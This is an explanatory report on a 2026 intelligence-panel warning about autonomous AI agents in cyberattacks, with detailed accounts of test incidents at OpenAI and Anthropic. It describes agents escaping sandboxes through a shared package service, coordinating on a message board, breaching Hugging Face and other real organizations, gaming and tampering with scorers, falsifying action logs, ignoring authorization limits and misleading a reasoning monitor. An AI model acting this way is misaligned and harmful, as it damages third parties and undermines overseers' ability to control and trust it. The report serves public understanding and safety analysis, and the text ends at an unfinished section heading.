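# The intelligence CIOs' August 2026 warning about autonomous AI agents and cyberattacks

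## What the intelligence CIOs said in Tampa

On Monday 10 August 2026, a panel of US intelligence and defense officials in Tampa, Florida, discussed the prospect that AI agents will carry out the major cyberattacks of the future. An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by running commands and using software tools. The officials were chief information officers (CIOs), who are responsible for an agency's computers, networks and data. They mostly asked for improvements to their own systems: faster repairs to flawed software, defenses that act without waiting for a person, and a reliable list of what is on the network.

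They spoke at DoDIIS Worldwide, an intelligence technology conference named after the Department of Defense Intelligence Information System. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which supplies intelligence to the US military, hosted the 2026 conference from 9 to 12 August. The audience includes companies as well as officials, commanders, academics and allied governments, according to an exhibitor's listing, SAP NS2's *DoDIIS Worldwide Conference*. DIA leaders pressed industry for technology they want on the same Monday, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *DIA Outlines 6 Tech Priorities for Machine-Speed Intelligence*. The CIOs were therefore addressing suppliers as well as colleagues, and describing a threat to that audience can be a first step towards asking for technology to counter it.

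Douglas Cossa moderated the panel. He is CIO for the intelligence community (IC), the 18 US government organizations that collect and analyze intelligence, and he directs their information-security policy for national security systems. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the IC, publishes his official biography, *Douglas O. Cossa*. Until January 2025 he was CIO of the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), where his staff ran the Joint Worldwide Intelligence Communications System (JWICS), the shared top-secret network of US intelligence. Edacheril "E.P." Mathew now holds that post. Mark Chatelain is CIO of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which produces maps and analysis from satellite and aerial images.

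Roger Greenwell is CIO of the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which is not part of the intelligence community. DISA provides the military's communications networks, and its director describes it as a "combat support agency". "The intelligence CIOs" is therefore a loose name for these four, three of whom speak for intelligence organizations. The panel may well have had more than four members. The 2024 panel had eight, including deputy CIOs from the CIA and the National Security Agency, according to a list that the 446th Airlift Wing, an Air Force unit, posted with a video of the session. The published accounts of the 2026 panel quote nobody from either agency.

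### The vocabulary of an attack

A vulnerability is a flaw in software, or in how someone has configured it, that an attacker can use. When the software's maker learns of one, it issues a patch to remove the flaw, and every organization running the software then has to install it. Until an organization does so, its machines still have the flaw, and attackers can often work out what it is by comparing the old version of the software with the new. A zero-day is worse because the maker does not yet know of the flaw, so no patch exists.

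An intruder who gets through one flaw usually arrives on a single machine with an ordinary user's rights. The intruder then tries to move to other accounts and machines until reaching root access, which is full administrative control of a computer. With root access, an intruder can read any file, install any program and switch off the logs that would show the intrusion. This takes patience, and much of the work is trial and error. An agent can do that work in a loop, running a command, reading the output and picking the next command. If the agent chooses and carries out the actions without step-by-step human direction, the attack is autonomous, even if a person chose the target.

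AI companies use cyber evaluations to measure how well their models can find and exploit security flaws, often with the models' usual refusals switched off. Testers run these evaluations in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep the model from affecting anything outside it. But the sandbox is also software that someone has to configure, so it can contain the same kinds of flaws the model has been told to look for.

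### Four claims of different kinds

GovCIO Media & Research reported on the conference in *Intelligence CIOs Warn AI Agents Could Accelerate Cyberattacks*. The headline covers four claims, one from each speaker, and some could be true even if others are false.

Mathew said that humans may not directly carry out future major cyberattacks and that instead "it will be AI agents". None of the accounts gives a date or probability for this forecast, or indicates how large an attack must be to count as major. As evidence, he cited tests at AI companies in which AI systems had broken out of their sandboxes to gather information. He was more worried that the systems had then communicated with one another, on their own, to share it. His description fits tests at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in which models reached real organizations.

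Such incidents are good evidence of what an agent can do once someone gives it a security task, and of how well its maker can contain it. They are weaker evidence for the rest of the forecast, because a major attack also requires someone to aim an agent at an important target, or an agent that does serious damage while pursuing another goal. Mathew's recommendation addressed the second possibility. Roughly 600 organizations connect to JWICS, so he wanted agencies to set clear boundaries for their own autonomous systems before an action by one of them could cascade across the rest.

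Greenwell said adversaries are already using widely available AI tools to find vulnerabilities in US systems and software more quickly. He named no adversary, tool or system in the published accounts, which is unsurprising for an official speaking publicly but means outsiders can't check the claim. His claim is also more modest than Mathew's, because a person who uses an AI tool to find a flaw may still plan and run the attack by hand.

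Greenwell said agencies therefore have to patch faster, but installing a patch often means restarting a machine or taking a service offline, and senior leaders need their information most in a crisis. "We can't afford the downtime," he said. He said the IC is working with industry on dynamic patching, which repairs systems as vulnerabilities emerge, without a scheduled outage.

Chatelain said the NGA had already brought AI into its main work, but that cyber defense was proving harder. He recommended using AI to spot threats in network telemetry (measurements that machines send about their own traffic and activity) and building systems that respond within microseconds of identifying malicious activity. "We've got to have a pacemaker basically built into our systems," he said. The comparison is fair, since a pacemaker watches continuously and acts without asking a doctor. The figure is harder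 to take literally, because a large language model needs thousands of times longer than a microsecond (a millionth of a second) to produce a single word. Either the response would have to come from simple rules that somebody had approved beforehand, with the AI doing its part earlier, or "microseconds" just meant "faster than people".

Cossa presented his recommendation as a precondition for everyone else's. Agencies need accurate inventories of their hardware and software, because they can't patch a server they don't know about. They need to know where each item operates on the network. They also need to know its age, because makers stop issuing patches for old products. Staff have to report incidents to the right organizations. An organization that lacks these "foundational cybersecurity principles", he said, "can't operate".

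Many of the problems he described arise because employees change systems without authorization, or without telling the colleagues whose systems depend on them. The remedy is change management, in which an organization reviews, approves and records changes. Automated repair strains that process because software can make thousands of changes in the time a review board takes to consider one. Cossa concluded that agencies will have to automate parts of change management as well. He also predicted that the agencies would be "surging patches for at least two years".

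Very little of this advice depends on Mathew being right. If human attackers with AI tools remain the main threat for years, agencies will still need to patch quickly and keep complete inventories, and the case for automatic response will still be fairly strong. His forecast affects how urgent the work is and what limits agencies set on their own agents, which are a hazard on a shared network whoever the outside attackers are.

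### Three accounts of the same panel

GovCIO's staff attended the conference, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Future of Intelligence Tech at DoDIIS 2026* (2026). Two days after the panel, the trade site ExecutiveGov retold the GovCIO report under the same headline, *Intelligence CIOs Warn AI Agents Could Accelerate Cyberattacks* (Bennet, 2026). The retelling kept most of the facts but gave several of them different emphasis.

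The biggest change is in Bennet's first sentence, which says that CIOs "across the intelligence community" are bracing for a future in which AI agents, "not human hackers", carry out the next generation of major attacks. GovCIO's report attributes that forecast to Mathew alone and qualifies it with "may" and "directly", both of which Bennet's opening drops. "May" is the GovCIO reporter's word, while the five words quoted from Mathew include "will", so it is unclear how firmly Mathew spoke. Humans can still order an attack that they don't carry out directly, but a reader of Bennet's opening could easily picture agents attacking without anyone having ordered it. Further down, Bennet credits the view to Mathew and says that agents "may increasingly" execute such attacks, which is closer to GovCIO's report. But search engines and social networks receive a second title for the article, *Intelligence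 Community CIOs Warn Autonomous AI Agents Are Reshaping Cyber Threat Landscape*, which presents the forecast as something already happening.

GovCIO and Bennet also differ slightly on the evidence Mathew cited. GovCIO wrote that he pointed to "a recent AI cybersecurity incident", in the singular, and then explained that he was referring to incidents at three major AI companies. That explanation reads like the reporter's own gloss, but Bennet attributed the whole description to Mathew. Mathew may have discussed all three companies, or he may have discussed one case and the reporter added the others. This matters when comparing his words with what happened in each test, because a detail true of one company's agents may not be true of another's.

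Bennet also left out most of what Cossa said, including the points about inventories, basic security principles and the two years of patches, but kept the remarks on culture and unauthorized changes. As a result, the panel seems more worried about rogue machines and less worried about routine security work than it does in GovCIO's account.

The third account is longer and comes from Carahsoft, which sells technology products to government agencies. *The Top 5 Insights for Government from DoDIIS 2026* (Shrader, 2026) ends its summary of the conference with an invitation to contact the company's sales team, which is a reason for some caution about its emphasis but not for dismissing its content. Carahsoft may have had its own notes of the panel, since Shrader quotes a full sentence more of Greenwell's remarks about downtime than GovCIO does.

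Shrader is the only source for several striking claims, including a fuller version of the sandbox story. In Shrader's account, Mathew described forensic research on an agent that had a simple task and no internet connection and began communicating with other agents to get around its constraints. The agents left one another notes on how to escape the sandbox, and exchanged views on attacking an outside platform to get what they needed for the assignment. This sounds like a single case, which is consistent with GovCIO's use of the singular "incident".

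According to Shrader, Mathew also cited a case in which AI agents gained complete root access to an organization's infrastructure in 13 hours, something that had previously taken a team of highly skilled human attackers. Shrader does not name the organization or the model, or say whether criminals, a foreign government or hired testers were running the agents. If the organization had agreed to the attack as a test, the result would show the agents' speed and skill, but a real intrusion would mean that part of Mathew's forecast had already come true.

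Shrader is also the only source for Mathew's phrase "shadow AI agents", which adapts "shadow IT", the usual name for equipment and programs that employees use without the IT department's knowledge. Mathew was concerned that one misconfigured or badly instructed agent could cause trouble across hundreds of connected organizations. Only Shrader reports a DIA pilot of an agentic platform that scans systems and patches flaws as it finds them, and Cossa's account of a routine security tool at the NGA that found a zero-day in a widely used commercial product.

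Some of these remarks may not come from the Monday panel, because Shrader arranged the piece by theme and drew on all three days of the conference. The first theme goes straight from the CIO panel to James Grimsley of US Transportation Command, whom the Department of War (2026), as the Defense Department now calls itself, listed among Tuesday's participants. Mathew took part in more than one session, and the Department of War (2026) also listed him for Wednesday. GovCIO Media & Research's *5 Takeaways from DoDIIS 2026* (2026) reports that he made a separate appeal at the conference for post-quantum encryption, which is meant to withstand quantum computers, telling the audience that "our very way of life depends on it".

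The two fuller accounts disagree on one attribution. GovCIO credits Chatelain with the call to detect threats from telemetry and respond within microseconds. Shrader credits Mathew with nearly the same list, plus a proactive search for vulnerabilities. Both men may have said it, or one of the note-takers may have misattributed it. The pacemaker line is a direct quotation from Chatelain.

A recording would settle most of this. *DoDIIS Worldwide Conference 2026* (2026), a page from the military's media service, DVIDS, has a dated photograph of the panel and seven featured videos but no transcript. In the three accounts, the only words about attacking agents quoted directly from Mathew are "it will be AI agents".

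## OpenAI's test agents and the Hugging Face breach

Mathew's story of agents that left one another notes on how to escape a sandbox fits a July 2026 incident much better than any other. AI agents that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was testing on its own computers got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. Nobody had told the agents to attack it. They were taking a test of hacking skill, many of them had tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and they looked for a way to cheat.

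Most of what outsiders know about the agents' part in the breach comes from OpenAI, which published a technical report and a shorter post on 26 August. Two research groups that OpenAI had invited in published their own review the same day.

### Notes between agents

OpenAI ran the agents in separate sandboxes and cut many of them off from the internet. They still needed to install software, so OpenAI let them download it from a package service, a third-party program that ran on OpenAI's network and stored copies of public software. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they all used the same service.

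On 8 May an agent in training received a spreadsheet task that depended on files on Google Drive, which it could not open. OpenAI said in its technical report that it had not meant to set an impossible task. The agent tried and failed to reach the internet through the package service, but saved a file there in the process. Four days later another agent, missing a protein database file, left a note in the service asking anyone who had the file to upload it. In the reasoning it wrote as it worked, the agent judged that this was unlikely to succeed. By 13 May other agents had found such notes and were adding their own, and OpenAI now calls the result a message board. Posting to it required no hacking because the agents used a login that OpenAI had given them.

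On 26 May, agents got onto the internet through a flaw in the service, with help from what other agents had posted. Around that time, an internal OpenAI team saw some forbidden internet access and an agent using the board. OpenAI's shorter post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), conceded that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", though the technical report used "could" instead of "should".

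OpenAI began training an experimental model on 11 June, according to the programmer Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. The company wanted the model to be unusually persistent and never planned to release it. On 26 June, agents taking a cyber evaluation called ExploitGym gained administrator rights over the package service. The next day, a monitoring tool flagged scanning inside the research network. Staff traced the scanning to ExploitGym and worked out that agents were using the package service as a message board and a route to other machines. The on-call staff then advised that there was no need to stop the run.

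That looks like a very bad call in hindsight, but a cyber evaluation is supposed to produce hacking, so an alert about hacking can look like a sign that the test is working. The responders may not have asked whether the targets were the intended ones.

The agents carried on for another week, until their activity overloaded the service and it went down on 4 July. This time staff found that agents had taken administrator control. They took the service offline, cancelled the agents' logins, closed the flaw, reported it to the service's maker and rebuilt the system, which incidentally wiped the message board. The evaluations resumed on 7 July. OpenAI says the leaders handling the outage did not realize that the board existed or why it mattered, although its responders had identified it eight days earlier. According to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face*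 (2026), the company "believed it had fixed the problem", but it had fixed only the software, and the agents were as inclined as before to look for another way round.

### The break-in and its discovery

On 8 July, a day after the restart, agents discovered a new way to leave messages in the rebuilt service and used further flaws in it to regain internet access. On 10 July, one of them found the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users, already exposed in a public dataset, checked that they worked, and posted them to the board.

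The next day, agents used exposed accounts and previously unknown flaws in how Hugging Face processed datasets to start running commands on its production servers, which run its live services. In under 13 hours, they went from one server to administrator-level access in several clusters (groups of machines managed as one system). By the end of 13 July, they had run code on 41 servers, gained root access on at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. They had also collected credentials for other company systems, including its messaging platform, and copied some private test data into public datasets.

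The damage could have been much worse. One agent altered a private code repository and proposed a change to the company's source code, which never went into a release. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets that its users download. Tampering with those files would have spread the break-in to a very large number of other organizations.

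Hugging Face caught the intrusion itself, using a language model to sort real warnings from routine noise in its security data. It closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, told law enforcement and went public on 16 July. The company already believed that an autonomous agent system had carried out the intrusion from start to finish, but it did not know whose system it was. It also reported that the commercial models its staff first tried had refused to help them read a log of more than 17,000 recorded events, because the log was full of real attack commands. The staff instead used GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download and run on their own machines.

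OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a worried customer, asking whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. OpenAI's agents were still active inside its own research network, where they gained administrator control of a cluster on 19 July. An alert about unusual account activity that day finally led to a full investigation. On 20 July, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them because the intruder had taken them, so OpenAI learned that its own agents were responsible for the breach. Responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July.

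According to iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, people familiar with the investigation told reporters that OpenAI noticed nothing until well after Hugging Face had contained the threat and the FBI had been alerted. OpenAI's own dates are consistent with that. The compromise of Hugging Face ended on 13 July, and an alert about something else exposed it six days later.

### Why the agents did it

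ExploitGym has 898 tasks. In each one, an agent has to attack a piece of software through a specified vulnerability and retrieve a "flag", data that proves the attack worked. Some tasks appear to be impossible because the specified vulnerability cannot be used for an attack. The test's developers did not intend this, but it is often hard to tell in advance whether a vulnerability can be used.

For 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%, no OpenAI model had produced a correct answer before the incident. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task isn't necessarily impossible, but the gap between the two percentages shows that the agents using the board were overwhelmingly ones that were stuck.

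The agents then engaged in reward hacking. Developers train many models by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. The score is supposed to measure whether the model did what the developers wanted, and reward hacking is getting a high score without doing that. In an old example from OpenAI, an agent in a boat-racing game learned to circle and collect the same targets repeatedly, and never finished the course. Part of the problem is that training also reinforces tricks that earn points.

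OpenAI found newer examples when it reviewed its training records. It had asked one agent to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent found a flaw in the test setup, copied the original and was rewarded for it. This kind of probing became more common during a training run that contributed to the persistent model. OpenAI says only that this "may have contributed" to what happened in July. That seems about right, because the company has a plausible mechanism and evidence that the probing increased, but no experiment that trained the same model without rewarding the cheating.

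The longer an agent worked on a task, the more likely it was to find the message board and join in. An agent that gave up after an hour would have failed the task but done no harm. OpenAI had let some agents work for far longer than its products allow, to measure the most they could do.

The agents also didn't need the attack to cheat. Within hours of setting up the July board, agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But they had read the published paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would check how they had obtained the flag and fail them for cheating. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the days that agents with a correct answer spent attacking another company had no effect on their scores.

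### What the outside reviewers concluded

The reviewers came from METR, which tests what advanced AI models can do, and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control. Three people spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. They had over 70,000 messages and files from the board and about 1,300 transcripts showing what individual agents wrote and did.

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Roughly 1,200 of them used the board, and about 700 of those took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Almost all the activity came from the persistent model. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood member of the team, attributed roughly 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI sells to the public.

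In its July announcement, OpenAI (2026) said that the models went to Hugging Face for test solutions. Reviewers later read the agents' reasoning and found that the most common purpose was to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it or tamper with it. Stealing answers was the second most common. Targeting the scorer is more worrying than stealing answers because people use the scorer to find out what a model can do.

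Some agents also tried to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained at least one falsified entry. The falsified entries the reviewers saw were all small trials and easy to spot, and the reviewers saw no agent succeed in altering the master copy. Nearly all of this effort was aimed at the automatic scorer, with only rare signs of an attempt to deceive a human. But the same technique would presumably work on a human reader who trusted the transcript.

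The agents used the message board to divide up work. One agent with a larger working budget than most sent out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. Other agents took on jobs from it and passed parts of them along. Some deliberately ended their runs early, at the risk of failing, so that the rest could learn how the scorer reacted. METR concluded that the group reached milestones that no agent could have reached alone. But agents also duplicated work, got in one another's way and ignored requests to stop.

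Many agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task and went ahead anyway. One wrote "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue" in a passage that OpenAI staff showed at a conference (SC Media, *OpenAI reveals agents planned ‘collective attacks’ via secret ‘message board’*, 2026). Another held back because it had no authorization, until a fellow agent posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline. It treated the message as permission, although the other agent had no more authority than it did. But some agents read the board, called the attack unethical and left, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. Training had given these models some inhibitions, but unevenly, and a message from another agent was sometimes enough to override them.

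The review is the best evidence available on what the agents did between 7 and 13 July. The reviewers took no payment, although they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the text, but METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the review's conclusions except where the text indicates it. METR also says it worried about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some judgments about drafting and redaction but not its conclusions.

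The larger limit is the scope, because OpenAI had asked for an analysis of only that one week (Fortune, 2026). The analysis excluded the earlier incidents in training, the adequacy of the safeguards and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation. OpenAI's account is the only source for the 27 June alert and the decision to let the test continue.

### Mathew's description against the record

By the time Mathew spoke on 10 August, both companies had published their July posts, and two OpenAI employees had given a talk on 5 August at Black Hat, a security conference in Las Vegas. The July posts were enough to support his description of test systems breaking out of their sandboxes, but not his main worry, that agents were communicating with one another. OpenAI's July announcement and its updates do not mention such communication. Hugging Face had written of a "swarm" of sandboxes, which hints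 at it but describes only what the attack looked like from outside.

The message board became public in a talk at Black Hat. A video of the talk went online the following evening and spread quickly, and Forlini (2026) reported that many viewers found the agents' collaboration especially unsettling. Mathew spoke in Tampa four days after the video appeared. The talk is the most likely source for his remarks, although an official in his position may also have had private briefings.

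Hugging Face is probably the unnamed organization in Shrader's account that lost complete root access in 13 hours. Willison's timeline, published three days before the panel, gives nearly the same figure, "under 13 hours", for the agents' spread through Hugging Face's clusters. If this is the same case, the attack came from OpenAI's test agents, not from criminals or a foreign government, and Hugging Face had not agreed to a test. "Complete root access" is too strong, since OpenAI confirmed root access on at least one production machine and administrator-level access to parts of the system. The 13 hours are counted from the agents' first command on a Hugging Face server and leave out the three days they had already spent getting out of OpenAI's network and finding a way in.

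Shrader's version also describes an agent with a simple task and no internet connection. That fits the May agents, which needed a missing file, but not the agents that attacked Hugging Face, whose tasks were extremely hard. Mathew or his note-taker seems to have mixed up the two groups. The mistake is small and doesn't change the main point, which is that the habit of leaving notes began with ordinary work.

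The August technical report put OpenAI in a worse light. It included the internal team's observation in May and the alert of 27 June, which are both missing from Willison's timeline of the talk. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) led with the missed warnings. On 10 August an official could reasonably have said that the agents slipped past the company unnoticed, but two weeks later it was clear that staff had seen some of the behavior and let it continue. Mathew's advice that agencies should set boundaries for their own agents still holds up well, but a boundary is of little use if the person who sees an agent cross it doesn't recognize the problem or can't stop the run.

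### OpenAI's forecast and the case against it

At Black Hat, speaker Michael Dalton said defenders should expect attackers to use similar "agent collectives" soon. OpenAI predicted in its technical report that attackers "will refine and distill offensive agent collectives" and turn them on chosen targets. It said companies should treat such attacks as a credible near-term threat and expect them to be more sophisticated than the July incident.

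This is very close to Mathew's own forecast, but the two aren't independent opinions if he was drawing on the same talk. OpenAI knows better than anyone what its agents did, but it has no obvious advantage in knowing what criminals and foreign governments are planning. It also sells AI models for cyber defense, which the report urges organizations to adopt more widely.

Critics can point out that OpenAI had turned off protections that its products normally carry, put agents trained for persistence to work on hacking tasks, and then failed to contain them. An expert quoted by Scimex (2026), an Australian science news service, said that "The AI went rogue" must not become a way of shifting responsibility away from the institutions involved. OpenAI's own findings give this view a good deal of support. When it reran the evaluation with ChatGPT's standard instructions and surrounding software,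 it found that they could reduce the agents' tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI also had a system for monitoring agents' written reasoning but was not using it on these tests. The company estimates that the system in its current form would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate is probably somewhat optimistic, because the company responsible made it with hindsight, but the accident still seems to have been preventable.

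The objection succeeds as an argument about blame but is weaker against the forecast, because an attacker would also remove the safeguards or pick a model that never had any. A test without safeguards is therefore closer than ChatGPT to what a criminal would run. The July attack used an unreleased model, about 700 agents and enormous amounts of computing time. Few attackers could have assembled all that in the summer of 2026, which is a better reason to doubt the forecast. OpenAI expects many other models, including ones that anyone can download, to reach similar ability soon. If it is right, such attacks will become easier to mount, and the forecast will depend mainly on how quickly that happens.

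### Congress, a German wiki and Medicare

Some of the first demands on OpenAI were for information. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) reported on 24 July that Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who runs a technology policy center at Georgetown University, said the company should share "far more details" so that others could learn from the case.

The incident added momentum to bills that were already under way in Congress. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act within days of OpenAI's announcement. Virtualization Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* (2026) notes that the posted draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, so the bill was not a response to the breach.

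The bill would require large AI developers to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful models, and to report incidents. It would cover companies with at least $500 million a year in revenue from such technology, and generally models that took at least $100 million in computing power to develop. Fines could reach $20 million a day, according to press coverage republished by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. The Department of Homeland Security could order emergency action against a dangerous system after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, according to another article republished by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu (2026). The director heads ODNI, where Cossa works, so the bill would give the intelligence community a formal advisory role in such decisions.

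A kill switch probably would not have prevented the breach, since OpenAI could have stopped the evaluation on 27 June and its staff decided not to. The reporting duty seems more relevant, because it would require a company to decide whether it is having an incident. Moran had introduced a separate bill on incident reporting in late June, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026). Lori Trahan, a Democratic representative with an AI bill of her own, told the same outlet that the breach could be the first in a series of escalating accidents and that Congress was "struggling to keep up". Six House members proposed independent security audits by government-accredited auditors, according to a report that Rep. Ted Lieu's office republished. On 6 August, four days before the Tampa panel, Lieu said on television that Congress needed to pass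 the kill switch bill that year, citing continuing unauthorized hacks by AI models.

More incidents came out in August and September. On 4 August OpenAI (2026) reported that its models had gone beyond the intended limits of tests at two outside organizations. In September Reuters revealed that a group of OpenAI agents had taken over a German wiki site earlier in the year. OpenAI confirmed this only after the story appeared, Nolan (2026) reported, and unnamed employees said they had known about it for weeks. The company replied that it had regarded the wiki case as misalignment, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions, and as similar to examples it had already published. It added that its disclosure practices "need to expand", according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*.

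Later that month the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced that an OpenAI agent had broken into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. The agent had read public and non-public files. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) quoted Albanese as saying that investigators did not believe the agent had reached any personal information. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reported that three other government systems may also have been affected.

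The Medicare break-in had happened on 19 June, three weeks before the one at Hugging Face. It did far less harm, but in one respect it is better evidence for Mathew's concern about badly controlled agents, because someone had asked this agent to research medical spending, not to take a hacking test. The agent failed to get non-public data from a health statistics agency, then turned to the Medicare portal and found a way in, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). It was an internal agent that lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, so the objection about reduced protections applies here too. But an organization that gives an agent ordinary research to do would not normally think of the agent as a security risk.

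Documents tabled in the Australian parliament show that OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, two days after the Tampa panel, following a review of billions of past agent runs. OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September, in an email to an address where members of the public can report security flaws. Staff first looked at the email almost 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learned of the incident nine days after it was sent. Albanese told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the company had taken "way too long". The Australian government has since set up a taskforce and plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027.

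## Anthropic's and Meta's tests that reached real organizations

On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI announced that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic began searching its test records for similar incidents and stopped all its cyber evaluations. By the next day it had found three cases in which one of its Claude models had got into a real organization's systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes them.

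The search covered 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude had attacked outsiders. Four of those six runs involved the same organization. The earliest of the three incidents was in April and went unnoticed for about three months. The two organizations that Anthropic managed to contact hadn't noticed anything either.

Anthropic's first search missed a fourth case. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, which had helped review OpenAI's incident, staff found a batch that the search had not covered. It included a January run in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked outside systems, which no one had noticed for at least six months. Anthropic disclosed the case in a long reassessment in September, after a wider search of about 481 million transcripts had found nothing else as serious.

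### What the Claude models did

All four cases began as capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to retrieve a flag from a fictional target. An outside testing company, Irregular, built the environments. Anthropic told each model that it was in a simulation and had no internet access, but the models did have internet access. The instructions set no limits on where the model could look for the flag. Anthropic had switched off the filters and monitoring that guard its public products, though the models still had their safety training.

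In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, Claude Opus 4.7 spent about 1,800 actions attacking its fictional target without finding the flag. Then it discovered a real company with almost the same name and attacked that instead. It downloaded the company's users' email addresses, read some of their chat histories and deleted an account. Three other runs of the same test also targeted the company.

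Claude Mythos 5 went to much greater lengths. It found a document telling the fictional company's staff to install a program from PyPI, the public registry of Python software, and saw that no program of that name existed there. It decided to publish a malicious one and wait for the target to install it. But a PyPI account required an email address, and the email providers it tried required a phone number. The model looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a number and tried to use credentials for online payment services, before it found a free email provider that PyPI had not blocked.

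PyPI removed the program within an hour, but 15 outside systems had already installed it. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security companies that download new software to check it for malware. One company leaked its credentials to the program, and Mythos 5 used them to get into that company's live database.

The third model was an unreleased Anthropic research model. When its target machine shut down automatically after 24 hours, the model searched for it by scanning roughly 9,000 other targets on the internet. It broke into one company's system using an exposed page meant for developers and a well-known technique for slipping commands into a database. It stopped when it recognized that the company was real.

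In the January case, the early Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own target by giving it a network address that clashed with another machine's. It identified the task as no longer possible and tried to quit, but a fault in Anthropic's test software stopped the command from working. It tried to quit seven more times during the run. Between attempts, it broke into a third party's machine, found a password in a file, gained administrator access and read one person's private information. The run ended only when the model had used up its budget.

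None of this took advanced hacking, and in each run a single model worked alone, for between 10 and 34 hours.

### Whether the models thought it was real

In July, Anthropic said the attacks happened mainly because the models misunderstood their situation. It said they had been told they had no internet access, so they mistook the real systems they found for part of the exercise. In September, Anthropic withdrew much of this explanation, saying it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said it believed.

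Mythos 5 gave the most cause for doubt. Early in the run, it wrote that uploading the program to the real PyPI would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then convinced itself that the internet it was using was fake, partly because the clocks said 2026. Researchers later showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence, one piece at a time and without the history of the run. The copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the run, the model clearly reached that conclusion after only about one in every 100 actions.

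The researchers also replayed the run from the point where the model was about to commit to its plan, and edited what it saw. Stronger signs that the internet was real raised the share of replays in which the model acknowledged that possibility from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about 45% of the time either way. Only a line stating outright that the host was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the program by its original route, and even then it searched for a simulated way to do the upload in 22% of replays. The model's belief therefore changed what it did only when it was certain of doing harm, whereas a careful person would have stopped once they suspected it.

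Opus 4.7 is a simpler case because it recognized the company as real. When researchers interrupted replays to ask, its answers usually reflected this, but 75% of the time they also included a claim that it had authorization. It had treated the company as a participant because the site was reachable from the exercise and had the right name. A record showing that the company was a genuine business did not change its behavior. A notice prohibiting access cut the rate at which it acted against the site from about 69% to 23%, and a firmer note from the operator cut it to zero.

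Only the research model stopped, and in July Anthropic was cautiously encouraged that it was also the newest. But in replays that began just after the model had recognized the real company, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. When researchers gave it a way to abandon a broken task without penalty, it did so every time within four turns of finding its target gone. Together with the eight attempts to quit in January, this suggests that a working exit would be an easy and fairly effective precaution.

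Two other findings bear on Mathew's advice to set clear boundaries for agents. A reminder to stay within the assigned systems made Mythos 5 stop 90% of the time if it came immediately before the model's next move, but only 40% of the time if it came three turns earlier. A boundary stated only in the instructions may therefore lose its effect quickly. A monitoring system that read the model's reasoning would have flagged only about 1% of its actions, because the reasoning led the monitor, itself an AI model, to treat everything as simulated. Without the reasoning, the monitor would have flagged about 50%. This is a reason for some caution about OpenAI's estimate that monitoring its agents' reasoning would have raised the alarm in time.

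Anthropic ran these experiments on its own models and relied heavily on other AI models to classify the answers. Edited replays can also produce behavior that the original situation would not. METR has agreed to investigate independently for an initial eight weeks, with access to transcripts and staff.

### Meta's case and the firm in common

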